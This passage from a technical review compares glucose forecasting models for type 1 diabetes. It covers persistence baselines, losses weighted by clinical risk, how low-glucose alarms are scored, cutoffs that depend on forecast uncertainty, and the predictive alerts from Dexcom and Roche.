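Running competing models on the same data makes their results easier to compare. *Forecasting of Glucose Levels and Hypoglycemic Events* (Prendin, Del Favero and colleagues, 2021) compared thirty algorithms directly because differing study protocols had made the published results hard to compare. Such tests often find smaller differences between models than the literature suggests. *Leveraging T1DEXI Study to Develop Deep Learning Models* (Calzavara, Prendin and colleagues, 2025) tested several networks on the T1DEXI data. Two LSTM-based networks had the lowest RMSE at every horizon, but all the networks performed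 comparably and beat a linear model.

Separate teams can also get the same results when they follow a fixed protocol. Sun and colleagues re-ran part of a published benchmark of general time-series models. Their results for persistence and four models at the 30-minute horizon on AZT1D matched the published ones to two decimal places.

To compare two models fairly at a given horizon, researchers need to agree on the following:

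- the same people and the same test readings, without smoothing or filled-in values
- the error at the stated minute, with the same way of averaging over people
- only inputs that are available when the model makes the forecast
- results for persistence and a simple trained model on the same readings
- the share of forecasts in each zone, separately for each horizon

When models can't be compared on the same data, skill is a better guide than RMSE. Chronos-2, a general time-series model that Sun and colleagues tested, had a 60-minute RMSE of 34.1 mg/dL on AZT1D and 20.8 on their second dataset. The errors of persistence were 36.9 and 23.1, so the model's skill was similar on both datasets, at 8% and 10%. For papers that omit a persistence result, *Glucose-ML* (2025) is a partial substitute because it reports the 30-minute errors of persistence and a simple linear regression on public datasets.

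Skill also helps to spot implausibly good results. Misplon, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Comment on Martínez-Delgado et al*, traced a one-hour RMSE of 9.2 mg/dL to data leakage. That RMSE would mean a skill of 79%, about four times GluForecast's at that horizon.

At long horizons persistence is a weak baseline, so a model can show skill without having learned much. Suppose a program uses only the last reading g and the person's average m, and moves the reading toward the average by forecasting m + ρ(h) × (g − m), where ρ(h) is the correlation between readings h apart. Its RMSE is √((1 + ρ(h)) / 2) times that of persistence. When ρ is 0.9, its skill is about 3%. When ρ has fallen to 0.5, its skill is 13%, although it has no information about meals, insulin or the current trend. A model that forecasts two hours ahead should therefore also have to beat ridge regression.

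The share of forecasts in each error-grid zone also needs a baseline at each horizon. In Xiong and colleagues' results, the share in zones A and B falls by only about three percentage points between 30 minutes and two hours, but the share in zones C to E rises from 0.4 to 3.6%, or from about one forecast a day to ten. Without the shares for persistence at both horizons, readers can't tell whether the model's advantage over it grew or disappeared.

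## Training models on clinical risk instead of squared error

Researchers usually apply an error grid after training a network to minimize squared error. Some have instead built the clinical risk of an error into the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, so that it penalizes a missed low more than a false warning of the same size.

### A penalty on the squared error

In 2012 Simone Del Favero, Andrea Facchinetti and Claudio Cobelli proposed the glucose-specific mean squared error (gMSE), which multiplies each squared error by a penalty P:

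gMSE = (1/n) Σ P(y, ŷ) × (ŷ − y)²

P(y, ŷ) = 1 + 1.5 × low(y) × over(y, ŷ) + 1 × high(y) × under(y, ŷ)

The four functions switch smoothly between 0 and 1. low(y) turns on as the reading falls below 85 mg/dL, and high(y) as it rises above 155 mg/dL. over turns on when the forecast is above the reading, and under when it is below. The penalty for overestimating a low reading is therefore multiplied by up to 2.5, and the penalty for underestimating a high reading by up to 2. Underestimating a low reading adds no extra penalty.

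The missed low in the earlier comparison of two models was a forecast of 115 mg/dL for a reading of 52. Because the reading is far below 85 and the forecast is far above the reading, the penalty should be close to its maximum of 2.5. Multiplying the squared error of 3,969 by this penalty gives about 9,900, roughly the squared error of a forecast that is off by 100 mg/dL at a normal reading.

This reverses the ranking of the two models. By RMSE, the model that missed this low and was exactly right nine times scored slightly better than the model that was always off by 20 mg/dL. The root of the gMSE is about 31.5 for the model with the miss. For the other model, it is 20.0 if its forecast at the low was too low and 21.4 if it was too high. But if such a miss happens only once in 25 forecasts, which cover about two hours, the model with the miss scores better again.

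According to *Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models* (De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi, 2020), Del Favero and colleagues found that training on the gMSE reduced the number of forecasts in zones D and E but made average accuracy worse. They used autoregressive models (weighted sums of past readings) and virtual patients. *Personalized blood glucose prediction* later used the penalty to fit two-hour forecasts for 100 virtual patients. On average, 1.7% of the forecasts fell outside Clarke zones A and B, nearly all of them in zone D, so missed lows and highs remained the main dangerous error. Some researchers use the penalty only for scoring, as in *Enhancing self-management in type 1 diabetes with wearables and deep learning*.

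### What a weight does to the forecast

Recall the person whose glucose has fallen to 90 mg/dL at noon, with a 30% chance of 60 at 12:30 and a 70% chance of 110. A model trained on squared error forecasts 95. If training multiplies the squared errors at low readings by a weight w, the best forecast becomes

a = (0.3w × 60 + 0.7 × 110) / (0.3w + 0.7)

| Weight on lows | Forecast | Clarke zone if glucose is 60 | Clarke zone if glucose is 110 | RMSE |
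|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | D | A | 22.9 |
| 2.5 | 84 | D | B | 25.4 |
| 10 | 69 | A | B | 34.3 |

With a weight of 2.5, the most the gMSE can apply, the forecast moves closer to the low but still does not trigger an alarm at 70 mg/dL, and it falls in worse error-grid zones than the unweighted forecast. The forecast needs a weight of just over 9 to drop below 70. At that weight, all the forecasts fall in zones A and B, but seven of every ten warnings are false and the RMSE is 50% higher.

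A weight of 10 on lows has the same effect as including every low ten times in the training data. The model then forecasts as if the chance of a low were 81% instead of 30%. If the inputs showed who was going to eat, the weight would change nothing, because each group would get its own correct forecast. Weights should therefore reduce accuracy more at longer horizons, where the inputs contain less information about the outcome.

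### Error weights by glucose range

Cichosz, Kronborg and colleagues (2021), in *Penalty Weighted Glucose Prediction Models Could Lead to Better Clinically Usage*, tested such weights at Aalborg University on 315,000 hours of CGM data from 225 people with type 1 diabetes. They multiplied the squared errors by 10 at readings below 70 mg/dL and by 5 between 70 and 100. The network's only input was the last two hours of glucose readings. They held back about 30% of the people for testing and compared the weighted network with the same kind of network trained without the error weights, two tree-based models and two simple baselines.

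| Model | RMSE, 30 min | Consensus zone C (%), 30 min | RMSE, 60 min | Consensus zone C (%), 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 26.0 | 0.80 | 41.5 | 3.46 |
| Linear extrapolation | 22.2 | 0.37 | 38.6 | 2.72 |
| Boosted trees | 21.0 | 0.68 | 34.9 | 3.45 |
| Bagged trees | 20.3 | 0.66 | 34.3 | 3.33 |
| Network | 20.7 | 0.57 | 34.6 | 3.38 |
| Network with error weights | 21.6 | 0.28 | 37.7 | 1.96 |

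At 30 minutes, the weights halved the share of forecasts in zone C from 0.57% to 0.28%, or from about 1.6 forecasts a day to 0.8. The two tree-based models had 0.66% and 0.68% in that zone. As expected, the weights raised RMSE more at longer horizons, by 0.3 mg/dL at 10 minutes, 1.0 at 30 and 3.1 at 60. At 30 minutes, the share in zone A fell by 1.5 percentage points and the share in zone B rose by 1.8, the same kind of shift as in the worked example.

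Linear extrapolation already had fewer forecasts in zone C than the unweighted network or the trees, and the weighted network improved on it only slightly at 30 minutes (0.28% against 0.37%). But the extrapolation result is odd. Its RMSE at 60 minutes is 38.6 mg/dL here and 60.9 in MetaboNet-Bench, although persistence has almost the same errors in both. Cichosz and colleagues probably calculated extrapolation differently.

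The study did not count false alarms, so it can't show how many extra warnings the weights would cause. The trial that supplied the data also excluded people with a history of severe hypoglycemia, who would need such a model most.

### Weights by Clarke zone

In *Clinically Accurate Prediction of Glucose Levels in Patients with Type 1 Diabetes*, Amar, Shilo and colleagues (2020) multiplied each forecast's loss, either the squared error or the percentage error, by a weight for the Clarke zone in which the forecast fell. The data were 9,083 days of CGM records from 141 patients of an Israeli children's diabetes center. The final model averaged the outputs of six networks trained with different zone weights.

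Of its forecasts, 99.3% at 30 minutes and 95.8% at 60 minutes fell in zones A and B. Compared with an autoregressive model, it cut the share in zones C to E by 60.6% at 30 minutes and by 38.4% at 60 minutes. At 60 minutes, the share fell for 123 of the 141 patients. For patients who spent more than 7% of the time below 70 mg/dL, it fell from 10.95% to 5.91%.

The same model had the worst RMSE of all the models tested at both horizons. Tree-based models beat the autoregressive model on RMSE but did worse on the error-grid zones. The networks also had a new design as well as a new loss, so comparing them with the autoregressive model does not isolate the effect of the loss.

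Two choices by Amar and colleagues limit what their test shows about safety. They left out forecasts for the hour after each bolus because a new dose makes glucose hard to predict, but a wrong forecast can be especially harmful during that hour. They also judged the model by the same grid they had trained it on. Cichosz and colleagues' test is more independent in this respect, because they based their weights on the glucose range and not on the zones of the consensus grid.

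Amar and colleagues repeated the work on virtual patients from a simulator, and every model did much better than on real data. The highest share of 60-minute forecasts in Clarke zone A was 82.3% on simulated data and 66.8% on real data. The early gMSE results also came from virtual patients, so they are probably too favorable.

### Adding the direction of change

De Bois and colleagues wanted successive forecasts to rise and fall with the readings. They gave an LSTM two outputs, the forecasts for 25 and 30 minutes ahead, and added the error of the change between them to the loss:

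cMSE = (1/n) Σ [(ŷ − y)² + c × (Δŷ − Δy)²]

Here Δ is the change between the two moments, and c sets its weight. A second loss adds weights from continuous glucose error grid analysis, which scores both the glucose value and its rate of change. Missed lows in zones D and E count ten times as much. Errors in the rate of change count only if they fall outside zones A and B of the rate grid.

They then looked for a compromise between accuracy and performance on the grid. Their algorithm starts from a network trained on squared error. At each step, it reduces the weight of errors in zones A and B by a tenth and retrains the network. It stops when the forecasts meet a chosen clinical criterion, or when their average absolute error exceeds that of persistence. The table gives 30-minute results for six people from OhioT1DM; "erroneous" is the grid's most serious class.

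| Training loss | RMSE (mg/dL) | Erroneous, all readings (%) | Erroneous, low readings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 20.5 | 5.1 | 57.7 |
| With rate of change | 21.5 | 4.1 | 71.1 |
| With rate of change and zone weights | 21.7 | 3.5 | 42.0 |
| Zone weights, relaxed step by step | 23.5 | 3.1 | 35.8 |
| No cost for errors in zones A and B | 47.7 | 2.4 | 7.6 |

Adding the rate of change alone reduced serious errors overall but raised them from 57.7% to 71.1% at low readings, which are rare. The zone weights reduced serious errors at low readings to 42.0% and increased RMSE by about 1 mg/dL. These figures are rough because they come from six people with large differences between them.

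The step-by-step version ended with an average absolute error 1% larger than that of persistence on the test data. Improving its results in the zones thus eliminated its advantage in average accuracy. The version that did not penalize errors in zones A and B had the best clinical scores, although its average error was 2.4 times that of persistence.

The field has no agreed clinical criterion for forecasts, so De Bois and colleagues tried hypothetical ones. They could get 90% of forecasts rated "accurate" on the combined grid for three of the six people, but could not get 95% for any of them. In a second group, made up of six people with type 2 diabetes, they reached 95% for four, partly because this group's sensors gave smoother readings.

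### GLIMMER and its gains

These studies from 2012 to 2021 are now mostly of historical interest. Later researchers have used weighted losses in larger networks and, as in the custom loss that Wolff and colleagues tried, in simple ridge regression. The most detailed recent example is GLIMMER, which *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting* presents as a way of training any forecasting network. Its loss adds up the average absolute errors in three glucose ranges:

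loss = w₁ × (mean error at lows) + (mean error in range) + w₂ × (mean error at highs)

A genetic algorithm chooses the two weights. It starts with 20 random pairs, trains a network with each, keeps the better half, mixes and slightly changes them to make new pairs, and repeats this 25 times for each person. It selects the pairs with the lowest RMSE on validation data. For the smaller of two networks, the weights averaged 3.29 for lows and 2.38 for highs.

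The loss averages the errors within each range before applying those weights, so a low reading can count far more than its weight of 3.29. If 4% of the readings are low and 70% are in range, one low reading counts (3.29/0.04) / (1/0.70) ≈ 58 times as much as one reading in range. The weighted median minimizes weighted absolute error, so if the code follows the formula, the person at 90 mg/dL should get a forecast of 60 even if the chance of reaching 60 is only 2%.

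The researchers report that the RMSE of 60-minute forecasts fell from 30.8 to 23.2 mg/dL, averaged over OhioT1DM and AZT1D, although such a strong weight should raise it, as it did in the earlier studies. The share of forecasts in Clarke zone D fell from 2.32 to 1.12%. A transformer's RMSE fell less, from 29.1 to 26.7 mg/dL. The loss probably does not explain all of the improvement, because GLIMMER also gives the network extra inputs, including a moving average of the last 200 readings, and the baseline networks may not have had them.

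The researchers also report a recall of 98.4% and a precision of 77.9% for the smaller network. These figures combine lows and highs, and highs are far more common, so they are of little use for judging its warnings of lows. Such a high recall is also surprising for forecasts made an hour ahead, because people have not yet eaten some of the meals that will cause the highs.

The paper makes one incorrect comparison with earlier work. It lists an RMSE of 34.33 mg/dL for the Aalborg weighted model on OhioT1DM. That number is the 60-minute RMSE that Cichosz and colleagues' bagged trees, which had no error weights, achieved on a different dataset.

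### The loss on another network

To isolate the effect of GLIMMER's loss, Namazi and Shakeri trained a network called PatchMLP with and without it on data from four clinical trials. The table gives the results for 60-minute forecasts.

| Trial | RMSE without the loss | RMSE with it | Consensus C to E (%) without the loss | Consensus C to E (%) with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
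| DCLP5 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 2.36 | 2.74 |
| PEDAP | 31.3 | 31.1 | 2.34 | 2.04 |
| IOBP2 | 25.9 | 27.9 | 1.39 | 1.06 |

No improvement close to the 25% fall in RMSE appeared. The clinical-risk loss reduced the share of serious errors in two trials and raised it in the other two, with overlapping confidence intervals in all four. In IOBP2, the model trained with this loss had the lowest share of serious errors, while the model with the lowest RMSE (24.1 mg/dL) had 1.31% of its forecasts in zones C to E.

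The results for alarms were more favorable. Namazi and Shakeri set each model's alarm cutoff to aim for two false alarms a day. A loss that merely lowered every forecast would gain nothing, because the cutoff would move down too. But in PEDAP, the trial with the youngest children, the network trained with the loss warned of 48.2% of lows at least 15 minutes ahead, compared with 38.9% without it. In the other trials the gain was 1 to 3 percentage points, which could be chance. So the loss may help a network recognize lows, at least in young children, who have many of them.

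### How a model could exploit the grid

A network trained on an error grid can learn the grid's boundaries instead of the risk they stand for. Under the Clarke rules, a forecast of 70 mg/dL falls in zone A or B whenever the later reading is below 180, and a forecast of 200 does so whenever it is above 90. A program could forecast 70 when the current reading is below 135 and 200 otherwise. Its forecasts would fall outside zones A and B only if glucose rose or fell by at least 45 mg/dL within the prediction horizon. These forecasts would be useless, because a person at 130 would get a warning of a low and a person at 140 would get a forecast of a high.

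A loss that ignores errors in zones A and B gives a network no reason to reduce them. This may be how De Bois and colleagues' last version combined an RMSE of 47.7 mg/dL with the best clinical scores. Their other versions, and those of Amar and colleagues, penalized errors inside the acceptable zones somewhat, so a network could not ignore them entirely. But a weight that jumps at a zone boundary can still push forecasts to just inside it, even where forecasts on both sides miss the low, as they do near the boundary between zones A and D at a reading of 65.

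If a model is trained on the Clarke zones and evaluated only on them, its score is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a model trained on squared error. Testing the model on a measure that was not in its loss, such as another error grid or a count of missed lows and false alarms, partly addresses this problem.

### Risk in the forecast or in the decision

Weighted training also produces deliberately biased forecasts. GLIMMER accepts that better detection can bring more false alarms, and argues that missing a low is generally worse than a moderate number of false warnings. That is reasonable for an alarm, but a pump using the forecast of 69 mg/dL from the worked example, where the expected value is 95, could hold back insulin from the seven people in ten who need it.

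The alternative is to leave the forecast honest and bring in the risk when someone, or some software, has to act. A model that predicts a distribution would give the person at 90 mg/dL a 30% chance of a low. If a missed low is k times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm makes sense when the chance p satisfies

p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + k)

With k = 10, the alarm should sound when the predicted probability is above 9%. With k = 2, perhaps for someone who is awake and checks the sensor often, it should sound above 33%, so this person would get no alarm. The setting can change from day to night without retraining the model, and dosing software can use the same distribution with different penalties.

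Namazi and Shakeri describe this separation of forecast and decision as an advantage of probabilistic models. *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction* presents a transformer that predicts percentiles of future glucose, and scores its 50th percentile with the usual error measures. The choice of percentile matters, since Isaac and Patel's network detected far more lows with its low estimate than with its median.

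Predicted probabilities help only if they are accurate, and they are hardest to get right for lows, which are rare in the training data. A network trained without extra weight on lows may learn too little about them for any later cutoff to make up for it, which would explain the gain in PEDAP. For a model that predicts the chance of a low, researchers could combine the two approaches by weighting lows in training, then correcting the probabilities before applying a cutoff. If lows count ten times in training, dividing the predicted odds by ten turns the inflated 81% back into 30%.

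## Warning of low glucose in time

A model makes a new forecast every five minutes. If an alarm sounded each time a forecast fell below the cutoff, a single approaching low could set off six alarms in half an hour. Warning software therefore needs rules for when to suppress alarms, and researchers must define which alarms count as correct.

### From forecast to alarm

Namazi and Shakeri count an episode of low glucose only if at least three consecutive readings are below 70 mg/dL, so a dip of five minutes doesn't qualify. The episode starts at the first of those readings and ends once three in a row are back at 70 or above. An alarm sounds when any forecast value for the next 60 minutes is below a cutoff, which can differ from 70. Another alarm can't sound for at least 60 minutes. An alarm is correct if an episode starts within the following hour, and each alarm can count for only one episode.

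Suppose the cutoff is 75 mg/dL, and at 12:05 the lowest forecast for the next hour is 74. The alarm sounds, and no other can sound before 13:05. Its score depends on what happens next:

- A low starts at 12:25. The alarm caught it with 20 minutes' warning.
- A low starts at 12:15. The warning was 10 minutes, so the low counts as missed if the test requires 15.
- Glucose falls to 72 and rises again. The alarm was false.
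- One low starts at 12:25, glucose recovers, and another starts at 13:00. The alarm caught the first low, and the second counts as missed.

Two numbers summarize a test of this kind:

recall = lows with an alarm at least ℓ minutes before they start / all lows

false alarms per day = alarms followed by no low / days of observation

Here ℓ is the minimum warning time. A late alarm lowers recall but does not count as false. Raising the cutoff detects more lows but also causes more false alarms, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate.

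Many papers instead report specificity, the share of low-free moments that a model correctly leaves unflagged. Isaac and Patel's network had a specificity of 95%. At that rate, it would still wrongly flag about 14 of the roughly 280 low-free readings in a day, which could mean 14 separate alarms or one long one.

Mansour, Amroun and Habbas (2025), in *Temporal Specialization in LSTM Models for Enhanced Prediction of Adverse Glycaemic Events*, distinguish scoring every reading from scoring whole episodes. Their models for predicting lows 30 minutes ahead, tested on the 12 people in OhioT1DM, had F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is best) of 0.61 by day and 0.68 by night. They list an earlier study that reached 0.89 on the same 12 people, but it scored episodes and counted warnings that came as little as five minutes ahead. The difference in scoring probably explains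 more of the gap than the difference in models.

A model's results also depend on how a low is defined. Erraguntla and colleagues at Texas A&M University trained models to predict only lows that last at least 15 minutes. Physician's Weekly reports a false alert rate below 25%, with sensitivity and specificity above 97%. Leaving out brief dips removes some hard cases, but it also suits users, who may not need to treat a dip that ends by itself.

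### Why false alarms are a safety matter

People who get many unnecessary alerts respond to fewer of them, and some stop using their continuous glucose monitor (CGM), so false alarms can lead to untreated lows. *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance with a Continuous Glucose Monitoring System's Predictive Low Glucose* (Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues, 2019) reports that inaccurate "nuisance" alerts are a primary reason people give up CGM.

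Suppose one alarm catches 90% of lows but sounds falsely so often that its user acts on only half of its warnings. The user then treats 45% of lows in time. If another alarm catches 70% of lows and its user acts on 80% of its warnings, that user treats 56% in time, so the second alarm protects its user better despite its lower recall. Nobody has measured these response rates for glucose forecasts well enough to do the calculation with real numbers, so researchers usually fix a tolerable rate of false alarms and compare recall at that rate.

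### Two false alarms a day

Namazi and Shakeri did this with data from four trials of automated insulin delivery. For each model and trial, they used a separate group of patients to choose the cutoff that came closest to two false alarms per day without going over. With these cutoffs unchanged, the trained models gave between 1.9 and 2.8 false alarms a day in the test patients.

They required at least 15 minutes of warning, about the time sugar takes to work. The table gives recall for the best of their seven main trained models, a simple model based on insulin on board, and persistence.

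| Trial | Ages | Lows per day | Best main model (%) | Insulin-on-board model (%) | Persistence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 14–71 | 0.4 | 91.6 (DLinear) | 90.8 | 74.6 |
| DCLP5 | 6–13 | 1.0 | 60.4 (AttenGluco) | 45.3 | 42.5 |
| PEDAP | 2–5 | 1.0 | 49.5 (GRU) | 31.3 | 30.0 |
| IOBP2 | 6–79 | 0.7 | 85.5 (DLinear) | 84.1 | 66.5 |

Insulin on board is the insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. Namazi and Shakeri estimate what is left of a dose D after a minutes as

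I(a) = D × (1 + a/100) × e^(−a/100)

By this formula, 74% of a dose is left after 100 minutes and 31% after four hours. The simple model uses ridge regression to make a forecast from only three inputs: the latest reading, its change over the last five minutes, and the total insulin on board.

In DCLP3 and IOBP2, the two trials that included adults, the insulin-on-board model came within 1.5 percentage points of the best model, DLinear, which is also linear and forecasts glucose from past glucose alone. Deep networks had a clear advantage only in the children's trials. AttenGluco, a transformer, caught 15 percentage points more of the lows than the insulin-on-board model in DCLP5, and GRU, a recurrent network, caught 18 points more in PEDAP. Even so, half of the youngest children's lows came without a 15-minute warning.

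With a cutoff above 70, persistence is the same low-glucose alert that every CGM user can set, only at a higher level. A forecasting model has to beat that alert to be useful, and its margin depends on the warning time. The table compares the percent recall of AttenGluco and persistence.

| Minimum warning | DCLP3: AttenGluco | DCLP3: persistence | DCLP5: AttenGluco | DCLP5: persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
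| 5 minutes | 99.8 | 99.4 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| 10 minutes | 96.9 | 90.6 | 82.5 | 65.6 |
| 15 minutes | 88.8 | 74.6 | 60.4 | 42.5 |
| 20 minutes | 75.3 | 57.5 | 43.2 | 28.8 |
| 30 minutes | 50.9 | 36.2 | 23.0 | 15.4 |

The transformer has almost no advantage at five minutes, and its advantage is largest between 10 and 20 minutes. At 30 minutes, the horizon at which most papers report their scores, it warned of about half the lows in DCLP3 and fewer than a quarter in DCLP5.

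Two false alarms a day is also a generous allowance. People in DCLP3 had a low about every two and a half days, so roughly six out of seven alarms were false. In PEDAP, where lows were more frequent, about two in three were false. Some of these false alarms may have correctly predicted a low that a snack or a pump then prevented.

### Lows soon after a bolus

Across the four trials and eight trained models, including the insulin-on-board model, recall averaged 49.5% for lows that started within 30 minutes after an insulin bolus and 67.6% for all other lows. It was lower for the post-bolus lows in all 32 comparisons, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 19 of them.

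Most of the gap in recall comes from the children. For the network trained with the GLIMMER loss, recall was 30.3% after a bolus against 60.1% otherwise in DCLP5, and 22.9% against 53.1% in PEDAP. The evidence from the other two trials is weaker. DCLP3 had only 32 post-bolus lows, in 11 people. The pumps in IOBP2 gave small automatic boluses all the time, so a recent bolus there gives little information about the situation.

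The boluses probably did not cause most of these lows, since rapid-acting insulin has its strongest effect more than an hour after delivery. More likely, earlier insulin was still active, or glucose was already falling when the person took insulin for a meal. To give 15 minutes' warning of such a low, an alarm has to sound before the bolus or within 15 minutes after it. A low that an oversized bolus causes two or three hours later counts among the "other" lows. The result therefore shows that warnings often come too late at a dangerous moment, but it does not measure how well models predict the effect of too large a dose.

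### A cutoff that depends on the uncertainty

So far the cutoff has been the same in every situation, but a forecast of 95 mg/dL is more worrying when it is less reliable. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, the chance that glucose will be below 70 is under 1%. With a standard deviation of 20, it is 11%.

Take the 9% threshold from the previous section, for a missed low that is ten times as bad as a false alarm. For a bell curve, it is the same as a cutoff of

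70 + 1.34 × standard deviation

or 83 mg/dL in the first case and 97 in the second. The forecast of 95 sets off an alarm only in the second. A fixed cutoff would either miss that warning or give needless ones whenever glucose is easy to predict.

Tan and McBeth tested two ways to estimate the uncertainty of a neural network's glucose forecasts. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. In evidential regression, the network has extra outputs that describe a probability distribution for each forecast. In one of their examples, the real glucose falls below 70 mg/dL while the forecast rises away from that threshold. The band of one standard deviation around the forecast still reaches into the low range, so an alarm based on the band's lower edge would have sounded.

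At 30 minutes, the plain networks detected 77 to 80% of low readings, the networks with dropout 87 to 91%, and the evidential networks 94%. Ridge regression with its own uncertainty estimate also detected 94%, but gave more false warnings. The area under its precision–recall curve, which measures the trade-off between detecting lows and avoiding false warnings over all cutoffs, was 0.88, compared with 0.94 for the evidential transformer.

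A cutoff of this kind is reliable only if the uncertainty is estimated well. An 80% range, for example, should contain the actual reading 80% of the time. Averaged over all such levels, the gap between the intended and actual percentages was 3 percentage points for the evidential transformer, 9 for the transformer with dropout and 12 for ridge regression. The dropout ranges were too narrow, so an alarm set at a 9% chance of low glucose would sound too rarely, and the ridge regression ranges were too wide.

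Tan and McBeth suggest choosing the cutoff based on a required sensitivity and an acceptable rate of false positives, but they don't report false alarms per day. Their networks forecast every five-minute step up to the horizon, and if the scores pool those steps, the early ones, which are easier to forecast, raise the sensitivity. The sensitivity of alarms that give 15 minutes' warning would surely be lower than 94%.

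The evidential distribution has a single peak, so it can fit poorly when there are two likely outcomes. The person at 90 mg/dL and falling, who will be at either 60 or 110 depending on a snack, has an expected value of 95 and a standard deviation of 23. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation puts the chance of a low at 14%, but the true chance is 30%. The alarm set at 9% would still sound, but one set at 20% to reduce false alarms would not.

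### Lows missing from a person's own history

An alarm can also fail because its training data contain too few lows. Someone who spends 0.1% of the time below 54 mg/dL has about two such readings a week, so a month of recordings may contain one episode or none. A personal model trained on that month would have at most one example to learn from. The same data are also too sparse for choosing a sensible alarm cutoff, because an alarm that never sounds would make no errors in a month without episodes.

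Villalonga's personal models missed severe lows in people with well-controlled glucose, while models trained on groups of similar patients avoided this failure. Villalonga had sorted the patients into six groups with K-means clustering, which puts each recording in the group whose average it most resembles. For the well-controlled groups, the group models also outperformed one trained on all patients.

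The group models need less data from a new user than a personal model does, though the software still needs enough to choose the right group. The comparison covers forecasts but not how many false alarms the group models would cause. That number matters most for someone who rarely goes low, because nearly every alarm will be false.

### Dexcom's predictive alert

Dexcom, a maker of CGMs, introduced a predictive alert called Urgent Low Soon with its G6 sensor in 2018. It sounds when an algorithm predicts a reading of 55 mg/dL or less within 20 minutes. The ordinary low alert then stays silent for 30 minutes to limit alarm fatigue. The low threshold and short horizon keep alerts rare.

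Puhr and colleagues, all Dexcom employees, compared the 30 days before and the 30 days after 1,424 people switched from the older G5, which had no predictive alert. The table groups their results by the threshold users had set for the ordinary low alert.

| | Alert at 70: before | Alert at 70: after | Alert at 80: before | Alert at 80: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time below 54 mg/dL (%) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
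| Time below 70 mg/dL (%) | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Time above 250 mg/dL (%) | 12.6 | 11.1 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| Predictive alerts per day | – | 0.9 | – | 0.6 |

For people with the alert set at 70 mg/dL, time below 70 fell by 0.7 percentage points, or ten minutes a day. More than 97% of G6 users left the predictive alert on, which suggests it did not annoy them much. But the study had no control group, it left out anyone who had turned the alert off, and everyone got the alert and a new sensor at the same time. Time above 250 mg/dL also fell, which a warning of lows would not obviously cause. Puhr and colleagues suggest that people ate less in response to earlier warnings. A better sensor, or the extra attention that comes with a new device, could explain both drops.

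Garg, Kipnes and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Adults*, checked whether the lows predicted by the alerts occurred. The G7 sensor uses the same alert, and participants could not see its readings, so they could not react to a warning. Clinic staff deliberately induced low glucose and measured blood glucose in the laboratory every 10 to 15 minutes.

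Of 17 alerts from sensors on the arm, 8 preceded blood glucose of 55 or less within 30 minutes, and 16 preceded a value of 70 or less. For sensors on the abdomen, the counts were 11 and 18 out of 27. Fewer than half of the alerts preceded the predicted value of 55 or less, but most preceded a low, and people would have been right to eat. The numbers are small, and they don't include lows that came without an alert. *Hypoglycemia event prediction from CGM using ensemble learning*, which reports an average lead time of 17.5 minutes for its own model, says the Dexcom alert is hard to compare because data on its lead time, sensitivity and false positives are lacking.

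Dexcom (2024) also cites a 12-week study of 29 adults with type 1 diabetes, who spent less time with low glucose after switching from the FreeStyle Libre 2 to a G7 with the alert. In this study too, the sensor and the alert changed at the same time.

### Roche's Predict app

The Predict app for Roche's Accu-Chek SmartGuide shows users a two-hour glucose forecast with a confidence interval, notifies them of a high risk of low glucose within 30 minutes, and estimates at bedtime their risk of a low during the night. Glatzer, Ehrmann and colleagues say its purpose is to reduce the stress of diabetes and the fear of lows.

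*Enhancing the Capabilities of Continuous Glucose Monitoring With a Predictive App* (Herrero, Andorrà and colleagues, 2024) tested the app's three machine-learning models on data from 306 people, 247 of whom had type 1 diabetes. The share of forecasts in zones A and B of the consensus grid was 99.8% at 30 minutes, 99.3% at 45, 98.7% at 60 and 96.3% at 120. In Namazi and Shakeri's four trials, the share for persistence was 99.1 to 99.9% at 30 minutes and 97.0 to 99.0% at 60. The app's results were within the range for persistence at both horizons, although the studies used different people. At two hours, about 11 of the app's forecasts a day fall in zones C to E.

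The 30-minute warning detected 95.2% of lows with a specificity of 98.9% and an average lead time of 16.2 minutes. That leaves little margin for sugar to work, and many warnings probably give less time than the average. The 95.2% includes lows detected with any lead time, however short, so the fair comparison is with recall at five minutes in Namazi and Shakeri's test, where even persistence had 91 to 99%.

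The night warning is much weaker, with a sensitivity of 55.3% and a specificity of 91.6%. Combined with its accuracy of 86.5%, these figures imply that lows occurred on about 14% of nights. In 100 nights, the app would warn correctly of 8 lows, miss 6, and give 7 false warnings. People are least able to notice a low when they are asleep, and Accu-Chek's *How to use the Low Glucose Predict feature* tells users that they may not hear the 30-minute notification then. It advises them to rely on the night prediction before bed, and says they can also switch on a separate low-glucose alarm. Because the prediction misses so many nights with lows, that alarm is the more important protection.

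In 2026, Pau Herrero and colleagues used digital twins to estimate how the app affects its users. A digital twin is a simulation fitted to one person's recorded glucose, insulin and meals, so that researchers can replay the same day with an added snack. In the noon example from the opening section, a twin could estimate where glucose would have gone without the tablets. Roche's *Glucose predictions can improve glycemic control* (2026) summarizes the results for 204 twins and 29,929 days from an earlier trial. The control twins followed standard guidelines for CGM users, while the others also responded to the app's predictions, with some randomness in their behavior.

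| Sugar per low warning | Time below 70 mg/dL (%) | Average glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 4.0 | 151.6 |
| 5 g | 2.1 | 149.1 |
| 10 g | 1.1 | 153.4 |
| 15 g | 0.8 | 159.6 |

With 10 grams of carbohydrate per warning, time in range rose by 3.6 percentage points and the number of low-glucose alarms fell by 67%. These alarms sound when glucose is already low, and the predictive notifications that partly replace them also interrupt the user.

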